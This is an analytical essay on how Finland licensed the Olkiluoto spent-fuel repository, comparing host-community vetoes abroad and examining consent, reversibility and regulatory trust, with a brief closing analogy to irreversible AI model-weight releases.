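Posiva has given no date for the first disposal, but Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (30 November 2026) forecasts a start in the first half of 2027. Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. When the government granted the construction licence, SBS's *Finland approves underground nuclear waste storage plan* gave the expected start as about 2023.

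### When did refusal stop being realistic?

The government could legally have refused the operating licence at any time before granting it, and STUK can still withhold permission to start. Parliament and Eurajoki's council had no such power after the decision in principle. The news site NordenBladet reported that the ministry asked for comments on the operating licence application, but the council had no second veto and could only have voiced its opposition if it had changed its mind.

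Industrial Info Resources' *World's First Final Storage Facility for Nuclear Waste Advances* mentions one key project worth more than US$560 million, a figure that excludes the decades of research. Because Posiva's owners pay these costs, refusal was easier for the state than it would have been for a publicly funded project, although the state would have shared the loss through Fortum. TVO and Fortum would still have had to dispose of the fuel, so a refusal would have meant paying for much of the work again. That future cost was a good reason to continue, although the money already spent was not.

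Expertise would have been harder to replace. In 2015 STUK wrote that society had to maintain the necessary skills for as long as the facility operated, especially in long-term safety. Posiva's specialists knew one site and one design very well. A refusal would probably have sent many of them to other jobs, and the regulator would have lost people too.

The greatest difficulty in stopping the project was the lack of another site. The fuel had to stay in Finland, and nobody had kept Loviisa, Kuhmo or Äänekoski ready as a reserve. Olkiluoto took 43 years from the government's 1983 schedule to the operating licence. If a new site took as long, it would be licensed in about 2069. The existing technology and data might shorten that, but Posiva would need another decision in principle and another willing municipality.

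A refusal would not have caused an emergency. The fuel already spends 20 to 50 years in pools before disposal, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The companies could have kept it there longer, but they would have needed more storage, which is expensive.

Whether the project could still be stopped therefore depends on the reason for refusing. Before excavation began in 2004, a government that had changed its mind could have stopped the project fairly cheaply. By November 2015 this was very unlikely. The government had said in 2000 that it would reconsider the overall interest of society at each licence, but STUK's 2015 statement only cites the earlier decisions in principle on that point. STUK was not responsible for reopening the political question, and Parliament had one day to raise it.

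Refusal on safety grounds remained possible for much longer. A clear finding that the canisters or the rock would fail could have stopped the licence even in 2026. A doubtful finding was more likely to lead to a delay, a new condition or a change of design, as happened with the clay. This may be because Olkiluoto is a good site and the problems were solvable, but reviewers with no alternative site might also have been slow to call a problem unsolvable. The long review shows that STUK could resist pressure over the schedule, but not whether it would have rejected Olkiluoto itself.

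### From the first canister to closure

Neither licence put any fuel underground. The physical commitment will begin with the first canister and grow for about a century.

| Stage | When | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel sealed in a canister above ground | After STUK allows the start | Store the canister or cut it open |
| Canister in its hole | Soon afterwards | Wash out the clay with salt water and lift the canister |
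| Tunnel filled and plugged | After about 30 canisters | Break the plug and dig out the filling, in rock that the fuel has warmed |
| Repository closed | 2120s | Clear the shafts and central tunnels first |
| Canisters may no longer be tight | In the very distant future | Recover leaking fuel, with a risk of contamination |

Until Posiva fills a tunnel, it can retrieve a canister with equipment already on site. Posiva and SKB have tested removing the clay with salt water, and STUK accepted in 2015 that the method works. After Posiva plugs the tunnel, retrieval is still feasible but becomes a mining project.

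Posiva will reach that point about a hundred times, once for each tunnel. The first tunnel is about 330 metres long and has room for about 30 canisters, World Nuclear News reports, so each plug will seal in roughly 1% of the fuel. At the maximum rate of 60 canisters a year, a tunnel would fill in six months, but the average over a century is closer to one tunnel a year.

Parts of the repository can still be rejected. Each deposition hole is 8.4 metres deep, and Posiva has to reject any hole whose centre is more than 25 millimetres off the vertical line. It will measure at least the first three holes as soon as it has drilled them. Its classification system also lets it reject an unsuitable hole, tunnel or larger area of rock. After 2026, decisions about particular pieces of rock are much more likely than a decision against the whole repository.

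The safety update is due by October 2036. If disposal starts in early 2027 and runs at the full rate, almost 600 canisters, or about 18% of the total, could be underground by then. If the update revealed a serious problem, there would still be time to protect most of the fuel, but Finland would have to decide whether to dig up about twenty tunnels. The actual number of canisters will probably be lower, because Posiva will need time to reach full production.

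When the licence expires at the end of 2070, up to 2,640 canisters could be in place, about 80% of the total. The government could then refuse to let Posiva continue, but that would mainly affect the fuel not yet buried, unless Finland also paid to recover the canisters already in place. The new Nuclear Energy Act allows an operating licence to be extended if the conditions still hold, according to Talousvaliokunta. The decision may therefore attract less attention than a fresh application would.

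The rules on retrieval have also changed since Parliament voted. A 2008 government decree dropped the general requirement that a repository can be reopened. Posiva still designed for retrieval because its own decision in principle required it, and STUK agreed in 2015 that current methods could recover the canisters without weakening long-term safety.

Keeping the fuel recoverable creates a security risk. STUK points out that spent fuel becomes more usable for nuclear weapons over several thousand years, as its radiation fades. Under Finland's safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency must therefore supervise the fuel for as long as anyone could practically dig it up. The closed repository should need no maintenance to contain the radiation, but someone will still have to monitor the site for digging.

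## What have host vetoes done in other countries?

Eurajoki's council held a veto that nobody could override, and it agreed to the repository. We therefore can't tell from Finland alone whether the veto helped or whether Posiva would have found a host anyway. Sweden, the United States, England, Canada and Switzerland have all let local or regional bodies refuse nuclear waste, though which body held the power varied. In Sweden and the United States, a national authority could override a refusal.

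### Sweden: refusals in the north, consent in the nuclear towns

SKB, the Swedish waste company, first looked for the best rock in the country. By 1985 SKB and a government agency had investigated about ten places and met protests at most. At Kynnefjäll on the west coast, residents guarded the roads day and night for almost twenty years, and the drillers never got in. *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007), a history of the search, links this failure to a change of strategy. From 1986 SKB argued that suitable rock was common in Sweden, so other factors could count for more. The Swedish Geological Survey replied that this might be correct but that SKB had too few facts to judge.

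Swedish municipalities had a veto over land use, so even excellent rock would have been of little use to SKB, the nuclear waste company, if the municipality was unwilling. In October 1992 SKB wrote to all 286 municipalities, offering a feasibility study that would not commit them to anything. Only a few responded, all in the thinly populated north. Storuman and Malå accepted studies and then held referendums. In 1995, 71% of voters in Storuman rejected any further part in the search, and 54% in Malå did the same two years later.

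SKB had meanwhile turned to municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. Östhammar, home of the Forsmark power plant, accepted a study within four weeks. Varberg refused one after a minor earthquake.

In 2009, SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar municipality. In 2011 it applied to build a repository there and an encapsulation plant in Oskarshamn, which already had Sweden's national store for spent fuel. Each municipality could veto the facility on its land. Oskarshamn's council approved the encapsulation plant in June 2018. Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with three abstentions, according to NucNet's *Municipality approves repository plans, paving way for gov't go-ahead* (2020).

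Östhammar's council had far more evidence than Eurajoki's council had in 2000. The regulator had supported the application in January 2018, a court had held a five-week hearing, and municipal politicians from every party on the council had followed the project for 25 years. But the council's meeting papers, Östhammars kommun's *Kallelse och ärendelista* (2020), still leave it to the regulator to judge long-term safety, including whether the copper canisters will last.

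When Östhammar's council voted to accept the repository, the canisters were still in dispute. In its *Statement of the Land and Environment Court* (2018), Nacka District Court had called the project permissible only on certain conditions, which mainly concerned the canisters' copper. MKG, which reviews nuclear waste plans for environmental organisations, thought the council had voted too soon. The regulator was still reviewing an experiment in which copper had spent twenty years in repository conditions. The copper had corroded extensively, according to MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*. A later vote gave the council better evidence, but the council still depended on the regulator to interpret it.

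The government approved both facilities in January 2022, and the supreme administrative court, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen (2023), let the decision stand. Nacka tingsrätt (2024), the court that issued the project's environmental permit in October 2024, explained that the regulator must still review the project stage by stage. In June 2026 the government approved the next part of the national research programme, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026).

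Unlike the Finnish veto, the Swedish one has an exception for nuclear waste. The government may approve a store or repository against the municipality's will if the facility is exceptionally important to the country and no better site exists. It may not do so if another municipality has a suitable site and would probably accept the facility. A law in force since June 2026, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), keeps this exception and makes a municipality's consent valid for five years.

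Kojo mentions doubts about whether the Swedish veto would hold in a real conflict with the state. The Swedish government wrote in its proposal for the new law, *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), that it should override municipalities only in very rare cases. Forsmark didn't test whether the veto would hold, because both councils agreed.

### Congress overrides Nevada

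In the United States, the *Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* gave the right to object to the state rather than the nearest community. Congress could then approve the site anyway by a simple majority in each house, but if it failed to act within 90 legislative days, the objection would stand.

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles north of Las Vegas, the only site under consideration. President Bush approved it on 15 February 2002, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, filed the state's objection on 8 April. The House of Representatives voted 306 to 117 to override the objection. The Senate majority leader, Tom Daschle, tried to let the deadline pass, as *Yucca Mountain Approved by Congress* recounts, but the Republicans forced the decisive vote and won it 60 to 39. Bush signed the resolution on 23 July.

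Being the only candidate had strengthened Eurajoki's bargaining position, but it weakened Nevada's. As the Institute for Local Self-Reliance pointed out, Nevada had no reactors, while the 31 states with reactors had 62 of the 100 senators. Those senators could send the waste to Nevada with no risk of it ending up in their own states.

The technical case was also incomplete. The League of Conservation Voters, which opposed the site, cites a report by Congress's audit office that listed 293 unresolved technical issues. It adds that a federal review board rated the basis for the performance estimates "weak to moderate". Finland's Parliament had also approved Olkiluoto on incomplete evidence, but with the support of the host municipality and the regulator.

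After Congress overrode Nevada's veto of the Yucca Mountain repository in 2002, the Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project. By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had fought the override, was the Senate majority leader. No spent fuel has gone to Yucca Mountain, and in late 2026 the United States still has no repository for the spent fuel from its power plants.

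Congress could remove Nevada's legal right to stop the project, but the state still had reasons to oppose it and seats in the Senate. Respecting the veto wouldn't have produced a repository at Yucca Mountain either, but it would have forced the government to look elsewhere in 2002, several years before the project collapsed.

### A willing district inside an unwilling region

In England and Switzerland, the nearest community said yes and a larger authority around it said no.

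Two districts of Cumbria, Copeland and Allerdale, answered the British government's call for places willing to consider a repository. Copeland contains Sellafield, which already stores much of the country's most radioactive waste. The government had agreed that the search could continue only if both the district and the county were in favour. In a 2012 telephone survey of 3,000 people, residents supported taking part in the search, according to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrians back repository site search*.

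On 30 January 2013 Copeland's leaders voted 6 to 1 to continue, while the county council's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against, which excluded both districts. *Cumbria rejects nuclear waste disposal facility* (Reece, 2013) lists doubts about the area's suitability among the cabinet's reasons. But the next stage would have consisted of initial studies of that suitability, according to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrian councils to explore radwaste options*. The county therefore used its veto to stop research before there was a repository to approve. It may have feared that refusing later would be harder, a reasonable fear given how difficult it became to stop the Finnish project.

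The government later began a new voluntary search. South Holderness in Yorkshire withdrew in February 2024, a month after discussions began. Lincolnshire withdrew in 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Lincolnshire withdraws from UK repository siting process*). The county's refusal had delayed the search by more than a decade, but the two remaining areas, Mid Copeland and South Copeland, were both in the district that had wanted to continue in 2013.

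In Switzerland, the village of Wolfenschiessen supported a proposed repository for low- and intermediate-level waste at Wellenberg, in the canton of Nidwalden, and would have gained financially from it. But the canton controlled permits for underground construction, and 52% of its voters rejected the project in June 1995. The developers returned in 2002 with a more limited plan for a test tunnel, and the no vote rose to 57.5%, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

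After the second vote, the president of Nagra, the Swiss waste organisation, told Swissinfo that he hoped Parliament would take the veto away from the cantons. Parliament did so in a nuclear energy law that came into force in 2005, although a national referendum can still stop a repository. In 2011 Nidwalden voted again, this time without the power to block a repository, and almost 80% opposed one at Wellenberg, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*.

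In 2022 Nagra proposed a site in another region, Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich, for all types of Swiss nuclear waste. It applied for a general licence in November 2024. Switzerland has thus reached a formal application without a cantonal veto, but it is too early to call this a success because neither the government nor the voters have approved the site.

The Swiss change also shows that a legislature can remove or narrow a veto. In 2026, Sweden kept the municipal veto over nuclear facilities but stopped classifying uranium mines as nuclear facilities, so mining no longer needs a municipality's explicit consent, according to World Nuclear News' *Sweden's Parliament approves reclassification of uranium mining*.

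Finland avoided a conflict like Cumbria's partly because the law gave only Eurajoki a veto. If the neighbouring municipalities that objected had also held one, Posiva might have been left without a site even though Eurajoki was willing to host the repository.

### Canada's volunteers

Canada's search for a repository site is run by the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit formed as a result of a 2002 law. When the search began in 2010, the NWMO promised to build only in an area with "informed and willing" hosts, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository*. That promise gave communities much the same protection as a veto, though it was a commitment by the developer.

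Twenty-two communities expressed an interest, and Ignace, a small township in north-western Ontario, was the first. By 2019 Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) had narrowed the list to two areas through technical studies and local discussions. In each area, it wanted the agreement of a municipality and an Indigenous nation.

Sarnia News Today's *NWMO selects Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as hosts for repository* (2024) reports that South Bruce, in the southern area, narrowly voted yes in a referendum in October 2024, but the Saugeen Ojibway Nation hadn't decided. In the northern area, Ignace had agreed, and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation announced on 18 November that it would move to the next phase, presenting its decision as an exercise of self-determination. Ten days later the NWMO chose the northern area, the only one where both communities had said yes.

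Ignace has no nuclear plant, while South Bruce is in the same county as one of the largest in the world. Canada's NWMO therefore found willing hosts away from the nuclear industry, which SKB had failed to do in northern Sweden. But Wabigoon Lake has agreed only to the next phase of the process, and the NWMO still needs federal approval before it can build anything.

### Did the vetoes help?

The table compares the places by whether they already had a civil nuclear site, whether the nearest community agreed, and whether a regional body could also refuse.

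| Place | Nuclear site in the area | Nearest community | Regional veto | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki | Yes | Agreed | None | Operating licence |
| Östhammar | Yes | Agreed | None | Government approval and environmental permit |
| Ignace and Wabigoon Lake | No | Agreed | None | Chosen, not yet licensed |
| Storuman and Malå | No | Refused | None | SKB went elsewhere |
| Copeland | Yes | Agreed | County refused | Search stopped in 2013, now back in Copeland |
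| Wolfenschiessen | No | Agreed | Canton refused twice | No repository |
| Yucca Mountain | No | No separate veto | State refused, Congress overrode it | No repository |

Supporters of vetoes can point to how waste companies behaved when they had to accept a refusal. SKB called the police to remove protesters from its drilling sites in the early 1980s, but ten years later it was writing to municipalities to ask for an invitation. The right to withdraw also makes it less risky for a council to learn about a repository, which helps explain why 22 Canadian communities did so. Ignace had no local reactor, so dependence on one can't explain its consent. The one government in this group that overrode a refusal still has no repository.

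A sceptic would argue that jobs, tax revenue and ordinary consultation might have been enough to win support in nuclear towns, with or without a veto. In the 1980s SKB opened the national spent fuel store in Oskarshamn and a repository for short-lived waste at Forsmark with little local conflict. According to MKG, between 70% and 80% of people in Östhammar had supported the spent fuel repository in polls over many years. Eurajoki depended on TVO and already had spent fuel in storage pools. Storuman and Malå were never promising sites, since Sweden's reactors are all in the south and many residents saw no reason to take the waste. Yucca Mountain also had problems besides the override, including a disputed technical case and a powerful opponent in the Senate.

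The sceptic's account fits Eurajoki and Östhammar, where consent probably followed mainly from local conditions. It fits Copeland less well. Copeland had the nuclear industry, a willing council and favourable opinion, but it lost its place in the search because the county also had a veto and used it. Who holds the veto seems to matter at least as much as whether there is one. In this small group, every project with a willing host and no regional veto is still going ahead, while regional vetoes stopped the other two.

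The comparison is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers only a few places, with projects at very different stages. A veto that stops a project may also have been the right decision, if the site was bad or residents would have carried an unfair share of the risk.

Trust in the state is another possible explanation. The councils in Eurajoki and Östhammar relied on their national regulators, whereas Guinn called American policy on nuclear waste "ever changing and nonsensical". A government that people trust may find it easier both to grant a veto and to win consent, so consent that results from trust could be wrongly attributed to the veto. If Switzerland eventually builds a repository at Nördlich Lägern, that may help to separate the two effects by showing that a trusted state can do without a local veto, though Swiss voters may still get to decide in a national referendum.

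## How do consent and the safety case support each other, and where do they fail to?

A safety case is an argument that a repository will keep radiation below a limit. Consent settles whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, to whom, and in return for what. The copper canisters would corrode at the same rate even if every resident of Eurajoki had voted for the repository. Posiva also could not have used a dose calculation, however low the result, to explain why people in Eurajoki rather than Loviisa should live near the spent fuel.

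Consent and the safety case cannot replace each other, but in Finland each made the other possible. The council's vote opened the way to the tunnels at Olkiluoto, where Posiva gathered its best evidence about the rock. Kojo argues that trust in the safety authorities allowed the municipality to discuss money at all. Many residents would accept a repository only if research showed it to be safe.

The council agreed to the repository before the safety case was complete, expecting STUK, the nuclear regulator, to stop the project later if it proved unsafe. That agreement made it possible for Posiva to pay for years of research. The arrangement fails if STUK would never refuse an unsafe project, or if the project turns into something Eurajoki did not agree to.

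### Do the safety limits already contain value judgements?

The safety case involves values as well as facts, so the two can't be divided neatly between voters and experts. The Finnish government chose the dose limit of 0.1 mSv a year, and also chose to scale down the dose from an unlikely event by its probability. Someone who fears rare large accidents more than frequent small ones would weigh them differently, and no measurement could prove that person wrong.

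American rules made a similar choice when they treated the risk from nuclear waste as acceptable if it was no greater than the risk from natural uranium. In *Burying Uncertainty*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1993) objects that the waste adds to the dangerous material already in the ground, that canisters may leak before the fuel has decayed to the level of natural uranium, and that the risk is plainly higher for the first few centuries. Engineers could settle only the objection about leaks.

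Shrader-Frechette also finds value judgements in the calculations, for example in the decision to trust a groundwater model for 10,000 years or to leave out a worst case. Her main example of misplaced trust is Maxey Flats in Kentucky, where the operators buried low-level waste in shale. They expected plutonium to take 24,000 years to travel half an inch, but within ten years of the site opening it had travelled two miles. The waste there had no canisters, so the case is weak evidence about Olkiluoto, but it does show how badly wrong confident experts can be about a model.

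The two kinds of judgement still differ, because other scientists can test the choice of a model by running a different one or digging a tunnel, but nobody can test a dose limit in this way. STUK checked models by both methods, through independent calculations and its supervision of ONKALO. The division of labour therefore survives in a narrower form, in which the regulator judges whether the evidence shows that the limit will be met and elected politicians have to answer for the limit itself.

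Politicians are also accountable for how much doubt they tolerate. If the starting assumption is that a repository does no harm, blocking a harmless repository is a type I error (rejecting a true assumption) and building a harmful one is a type II error (keeping a false assumption). Shrader-Frechette argues that when the uncertainty is serious and the possible harm is great, governments should mainly guard against building a harmful repository.

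A project passes the Finnish test for a decision in principle unless somebody finds a reason against it. Shrader-Frechette criticises the US Department of Energy for very similar reasoning. The department admitted that it could not reach a conclusion about the future climate at a possible site, but said the evidence did not show that the site was likely to fail. She calls this an appeal to ignorance, because a lack of evidence against a site is not evidence for it.

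The Finnish test avoids that mistake as long as people treat a pass as permission to keep investigating. The government nearly made that mistake in December 2000, when it called the method safe according to current knowledge.

Shrader-Frechette's rule is harder to apply than it looks, because storing the fuel in pools can also do harm. A cautious government would want to avoid wrongly assuming that either pool storage or permanent disposal is harmless. She answers that permanent disposal is the more uncertain of the two. STUK compared the options for Finland and concluded the opposite, so the disagreement is partly about evidence.

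### Was the consent informed?

Doctors and philosophers developed the idea of informed consent after the Nuremberg trials exposed Nazi experiments on prisoners. Shrader-Frechette lists its four usual elements:

- disclosure of the relevant information
- understanding of that information
- freedom from coercion and manipulation
- competence to decide

She concludes that nobody can yet give informed consent to a permanent repository, because too much about its safety is unknown for anyone to disclose or understand.

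This asks too much, because by her own account disclosure requires professionals above all not to hide their uncertainty. Patients can validly consent to a drug trial without knowing whether the drug works, if the doctors have told them that nobody knows. STUK had disclosed the main gaps in Posiva's evidence, so the gaps did not by themselves make the council's consent uninformed. It matters more that councillors had little time and no expert of their own to explain what the gaps meant.

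Defenders of the procedure add that the decision was only consent to continue. STUK took the same view in the appraisal edited by Ruokola, calling the decision in principle an "important interim milestone" and naming three later ones: the construction licence, the operating licence and the decision to close the repository. It also cited the explanatory memorandum to the Nuclear Energy Act, according to which a disposal project should reach the government early, so that the government can decide whether continuing is justified.

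The reply works well for the government, which could still refuse each licence, but badly for Eurajoki. A patient can leave a drug trial when the early results look bad, but the council had no later vote. In January 2000 it agreed all at once to the research, the construction and a century of operation, whatever the research found. In practice it authorised STUK to decide on its behalf and could not withdraw that authority.

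A second council vote after the underground research would have fixed this, but it would also have let a new council cancel the project after Posiva had spent heavily on tunnels. Posiva might never have dug them on those terms. A narrower rule might have been enough, such as returning the question to the council if STUK found that a central assumption of the original application had failed, or if Posiva wanted to change one of the barriers. Replacing the clay in the 2020s would clearly have qualified.

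### Was it free?

Money can also undermine consent. Shrader-Frechette gives the example of prisoners who join medical experiments in return for early parole, an offer so attractive that it hardly leaves them a choice. She makes a similar complaint about American nuclear waste law. In 1987 Congress offered $5 million to $20 million a year to a state or tribe that hosted a repository or storage site, but a state had to give up its right to object to receive the money. The nuclear industry also planned a $9 million advertising campaign in Nevada, when 80% of Nevadans opposed the repository at Yucca Mountain.

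Her evidence partly contradicts her argument, though. Nevadans kept refusing despite the money offered, so a large payment does not always overwhelm people's judgement.

Many specialists now regard payments as part of good practice. According to Kari and colleagues, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts benefit packages, voluntary participation, a right of veto and joint work on the facility among the main components of a partnership between a waste company and its host. The model comes from Belgium, where the waste agency started from the idea that local people should define their own interests. On this view, Eurajoki's leaders would have served their residents worse by agreeing to the repository and asking for nothing.

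We can judge how free the council was partly by what it would have lost by refusing. Eurajoki would have kept the reactors and the tax revenue from them. It would have missed out on the repository's tax revenue and the loan for a new home for the elderly, but it did not have these yet, so refusing would have left it roughly where it started.

TVO's appeals against its property tax were different because they took away money that Eurajoki had already received. There is no evidence that TVO appealed to put pressure on the council, but the appeals are the strongest reason to doubt that Eurajoki chose freely.

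Shrader-Frechette doubts that anyone should be able to buy people's acceptance of a risk to their lives. The safety rules partly address this concern, because the dose limit stays the same whatever a host negotiates. Eurajoki could accept payment for traffic, land and a possible loss of reputation, but not for exposing its residents to more radiation than the limit allows.

The bargaining affected the safety debate once, when the companies got the municipality to delete its reference to increased safety risks, but it did not change the limit or STUK's review. Kojo observes that TVO and Posiva cannot have been fully committed to the participatory approach they had developed since the early 1990s if they were willing to settle so much in closed negotiations. Publishing the minutes promptly would have let residents follow the negotiations, and the municipality could still have bargained just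 as hard.

### Who could consent for the neighbours and for later generations?

The neighbouring municipalities had no veto, but according to the Finnish Government, Posiva delivered its report on the project to every household there and in Eurajoki. Finland also informed Sweden under a 1976 Nordic agreement, and the Swedish nuclear inspectorate sent a statement. None of this amounts to consent, because a government can hear objections and still overrule them.

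Parliament represented the people of Lappi and Kiukainen as well as those of Eurajoki, and it could have overturned the decision in principle. Any national project needs a body that can decide for people who disagree, and an elected parliament has a better claim to do so than a company or a ministry. But a few thousand people in a small municipality have very little influence on a chamber of 200.

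The safety assessment offers some support for giving Eurajoki a special say. It calculated doses to people who drink from a shallow well, presumably close to the repository, so Eurajoki's residents would face most of the long-term risk. But neighbouring municipalities share the risks of transport.

Parliament cannot represent people who will live thousands of years from now. Shrader-Frechette gives three reasons why the living cannot consent for them the way a guardian does for a child. First, the two or three generations that use nuclear electricity are a small minority of everyone the waste will affect. Second, when she wrote, most Americans doubted that safe disposal was possible, so there is little reason to think that their descendants would agree to it. Third, the benefits and burdens are uneven. She cites the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people have to put up with a majority's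 unjust laws only if the burden of injustice spreads more or less evenly over time.

The argument about minorities is too broad. It would rule out every decision with lasting effects, because no generation can win a majority across all of time. That includes Shrader-Frechette's preferred option of keeping the waste in monitored storage for about a century, with the host community's agreement, while research continues. The argument from opinion polls would have favoured disposal in Finland, where supporters of disposal at Olkiluoto outnumbered opponents by two to one in 2007.

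Storage and burial both divide benefits and burdens unevenly, because people alive today got the electricity and their descendants will get the waste. Later generations have consented to neither method.

The better reply appeals to duty. Parents have duties to children who never asked to be born, as the philosopher Daniel Callahan points out in an argument that Shrader-Frechette adopts. The Finnish government reasoned similarly when it wrote that the waste must not "constitute a burden or impose a management obligation" on future generations.

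The philosopher Derek Parfit found a puzzle in duties to future people. A major policy changes how people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Someone harmed by a leak in 10,000 years would probably never have existed under a different policy, so it is hard to say the policy made that person worse off. Parfit concluded that duties to future people cannot depend on harm to particular individuals.

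Shrader-Frechette replies with the example of a flight attendant who fails to close a cabin door properly and so wrongs whichever passengers get hurt. This doesn't quite answer Parfit, because the open door doesn't affect who exists. But it does show that people can have a duty of care without knowing whom it protects. A dose limit works in much the same way, since it applies to whoever is drinking from the well.

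Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which a decision has because people took part in making it, from output legitimacy, which it has because it serves them well. The votes by Eurajoki and Parliament gave the repository decision input legitimacy for people alive in 2000. Later generations could not take part, so for them the decision can have only output legitimacy, and the safety case has to show that it will serve them well.

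Nobody alive today will see whether the repository works for 100,000 years, so people have to judge it by the safety case. They may accept drawbacks for themselves, but they have no right to accept a weaker limit for future people, who have no vote. Consistent with this, Posiva's application followed the principle that the predicted health effects on future generations should be no greater than those considered acceptable today. This duty to future people does not determine whether the fuel should be buried or stored.

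### Does trust weaken scrutiny?

Later generations depend entirely on the safety case, so it matters who checks it. The main checker is STUK, which 82% of Finns trust as a source of information, according to *Healthy mistrust or complacent confidence?* (Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of how the leading newspapers in Finland and France covered their countries' repositories. The chair of Eurajoki's council told *Helsingin Sanomat* in 2013 that if STUK considered the plan safe enough, the municipality would agree.

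The newspaper study covers 135 articles in *Helsingin Sanomat* and 171 in *Le Monde* from 2005 to 2018. The Finnish paper mostly repeated the views of the government and the industry. It presented the project as careful and close to schedule, and only a few stories mentioned that copper might corrode faster than expected. When it reported the Swedish copper experiments, it passed on Posiva's answer that the test conditions differed from those in the repository. *Le Monde* gave much more space to opponents, disputed costs and broken promises. It also reported the objection that burial takes a choice away from later generations, whereas *Helsingin Sanomat* followed the government in stressing that burial spares them a task.

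Lehtonen and colleagues suggest that *Helsingin Sanomat* may have failed as a watchdog and encouraged untested trust, or that scrutiny may take a quieter form in a country whose institutions rely on trust and where constant conflict could do more harm than good. They think the second explanation is less likely because Sweden is just as trusting and has almost the same repository design, but has a more critical press.

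The Swedish comparison is useful but not decisive. The scientists who challenged the copper canisters worked in Stockholm and a Swedish court took up their concerns, so Swedish journalists had more domestic conflict to report. The study also begins five years after Eurajoki's vote, and it can't show that tougher journalism would have uncovered a fault.

*Trust, mistrust and distrust as blind spots of Social Licence to Operate* (Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as believing without knowing, mistrust as doubt that leaves room for the other side to prove itself, and distrust as the settled belief that the other side is not trustworthy. Mistrust can be useful because it can prompt people to ask questions and look for information. A regulator can answer a mistrustful council's doubts with evidence, but this may achieve little if the council is distrustful.

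A common view in business studies is that a company has its strongest local approval once the community takes trust in it for granted. Critics of this view warn that where one side has much more power, such trust may reflect dependence more than real approval. In Eurajoki, both approval and dependence are plausible explanations.

They also list independent technical oversight bodies for Sweden (the National Council for Nuclear Waste) and France (the National Review Board), but none for Finland. Finland did have advisory committees and outside reviewers, but none worked for the municipality. Kari and colleagues describe Östhammar, the Swedish host, as an "involved partner" that challenges the waste company and the authorities and sometimes changes what they do, but they see Eurajoki more as a bystander.

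A defender of the Finnish approach could say that STUK earned its reputation by making Posiva wait for the operating licence, and that even a suspicious public could hardly have demanded more of the regulator. Mistrust also has drawbacks. In France, local resistance to site investigations led the government to suspend them in 1990, and opponents later disrupted a public debate on the repository so thoroughly that it no longer served its purpose.

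The conflict in France led to independent reviewers, local oversight committees and a commitment to reversible disposal, though this doesn't prove that the French repository will be safer than the Finnish one. High trust in a good regulator is reasonable, but it gives people less reason to check whether the regulator is still good.

### How many independent checks were there?

The effect of relying on one checker is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a project has a serious hidden fault and has to pass three decision steps: a regulator, a council and a parliament. Each has a 50% chance of noticing the fault. If they judge independently, the fault gets past all three only one time in eight:

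0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The three steps together catch 87.5% of bad projects. If the council and the parliament simply adopt the regulator's view, the three steps catch only the 50% that the regulator would catch alone.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let *c* be the chance that the council copies the regulator, and the same for the parliament, with each making that choice separately. Otherwise each makes its own 50% judgement. The chance that all three miss the fault is then:

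0.5 × (c + 0.5 × (1 − c))²

| How often each later body copies the regulator | Bad projects caught |
|---|---|
| Never | 87.5% |
| Half the time | 71.9% |
| 80% of the time | 59.5% |
| Always | 50% |

On long-term safety, Finland in 2000 and 2001 was probably near the bottom of this table, because Eurajoki's council and Parliament's Economic Affairs Committee both relied on STUK. The Environment Committee was a partial exception because it heard the project's critics. Even so, the long list of approvals made the project look more thoroughly checked to the public than it was. Lehtonen and colleagues note in their newspaper study that many people took the decision in principle to mean that the waste problem had been solved.

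Relying on a good regulator can work better than judging independently. A hypothetical regulator that caught 90% of bad projects would do better than three independent judges who each caught half, and so 87.5% between them. If the council and the parliament also made their own judgements, and each caught only 10% of bad projects, the total would rise from 90% to just 91.9%. Independent checks by non-experts add little to a strong expert review, which is the best defence of the Eurajoki councillors' reliance on the regulator.

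Independence also has a price. If each body wrongly stopped a sound project 20% of the time, three independent bodies would stop almost half of all sound projects:

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488

With two followers, the figure would stay at 20%. A country that badly needs a repository might accept fewer checks, while one that fears an irreversible mistake would want more.

The number of real checks also depends on the type of fault. Only the council's vote could settle whether Eurajoki wanted the repository, since STUK could not judge that. The government also made its own judgement about the repository's size. The separate steps were real checks on these questions. The copying mattered for long-term safety, where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

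STUK's later reviews, in 2015 and 2026, were more likely to find a fault because they had far better evidence. But when an organisation reviews a case again, it is less likely to catch a fault that comes from its own way of thinking. STUK had chosen even the ten foreign experts who reviewed Posiva's evidence in 1999. A publicly funded expert for the municipality could have helped catch such a fault, as could a permanent review council like Sweden's.

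## What would the Finnish procedure mean for irreversible AI decisions?

Some AI decisions are also impossible to undo. The clearest example is publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct the model, watch for misuse or switch it off. Once it publishes them, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and train it further, and the company can't recall the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible in this sense and argues that this makes every step before release more important.

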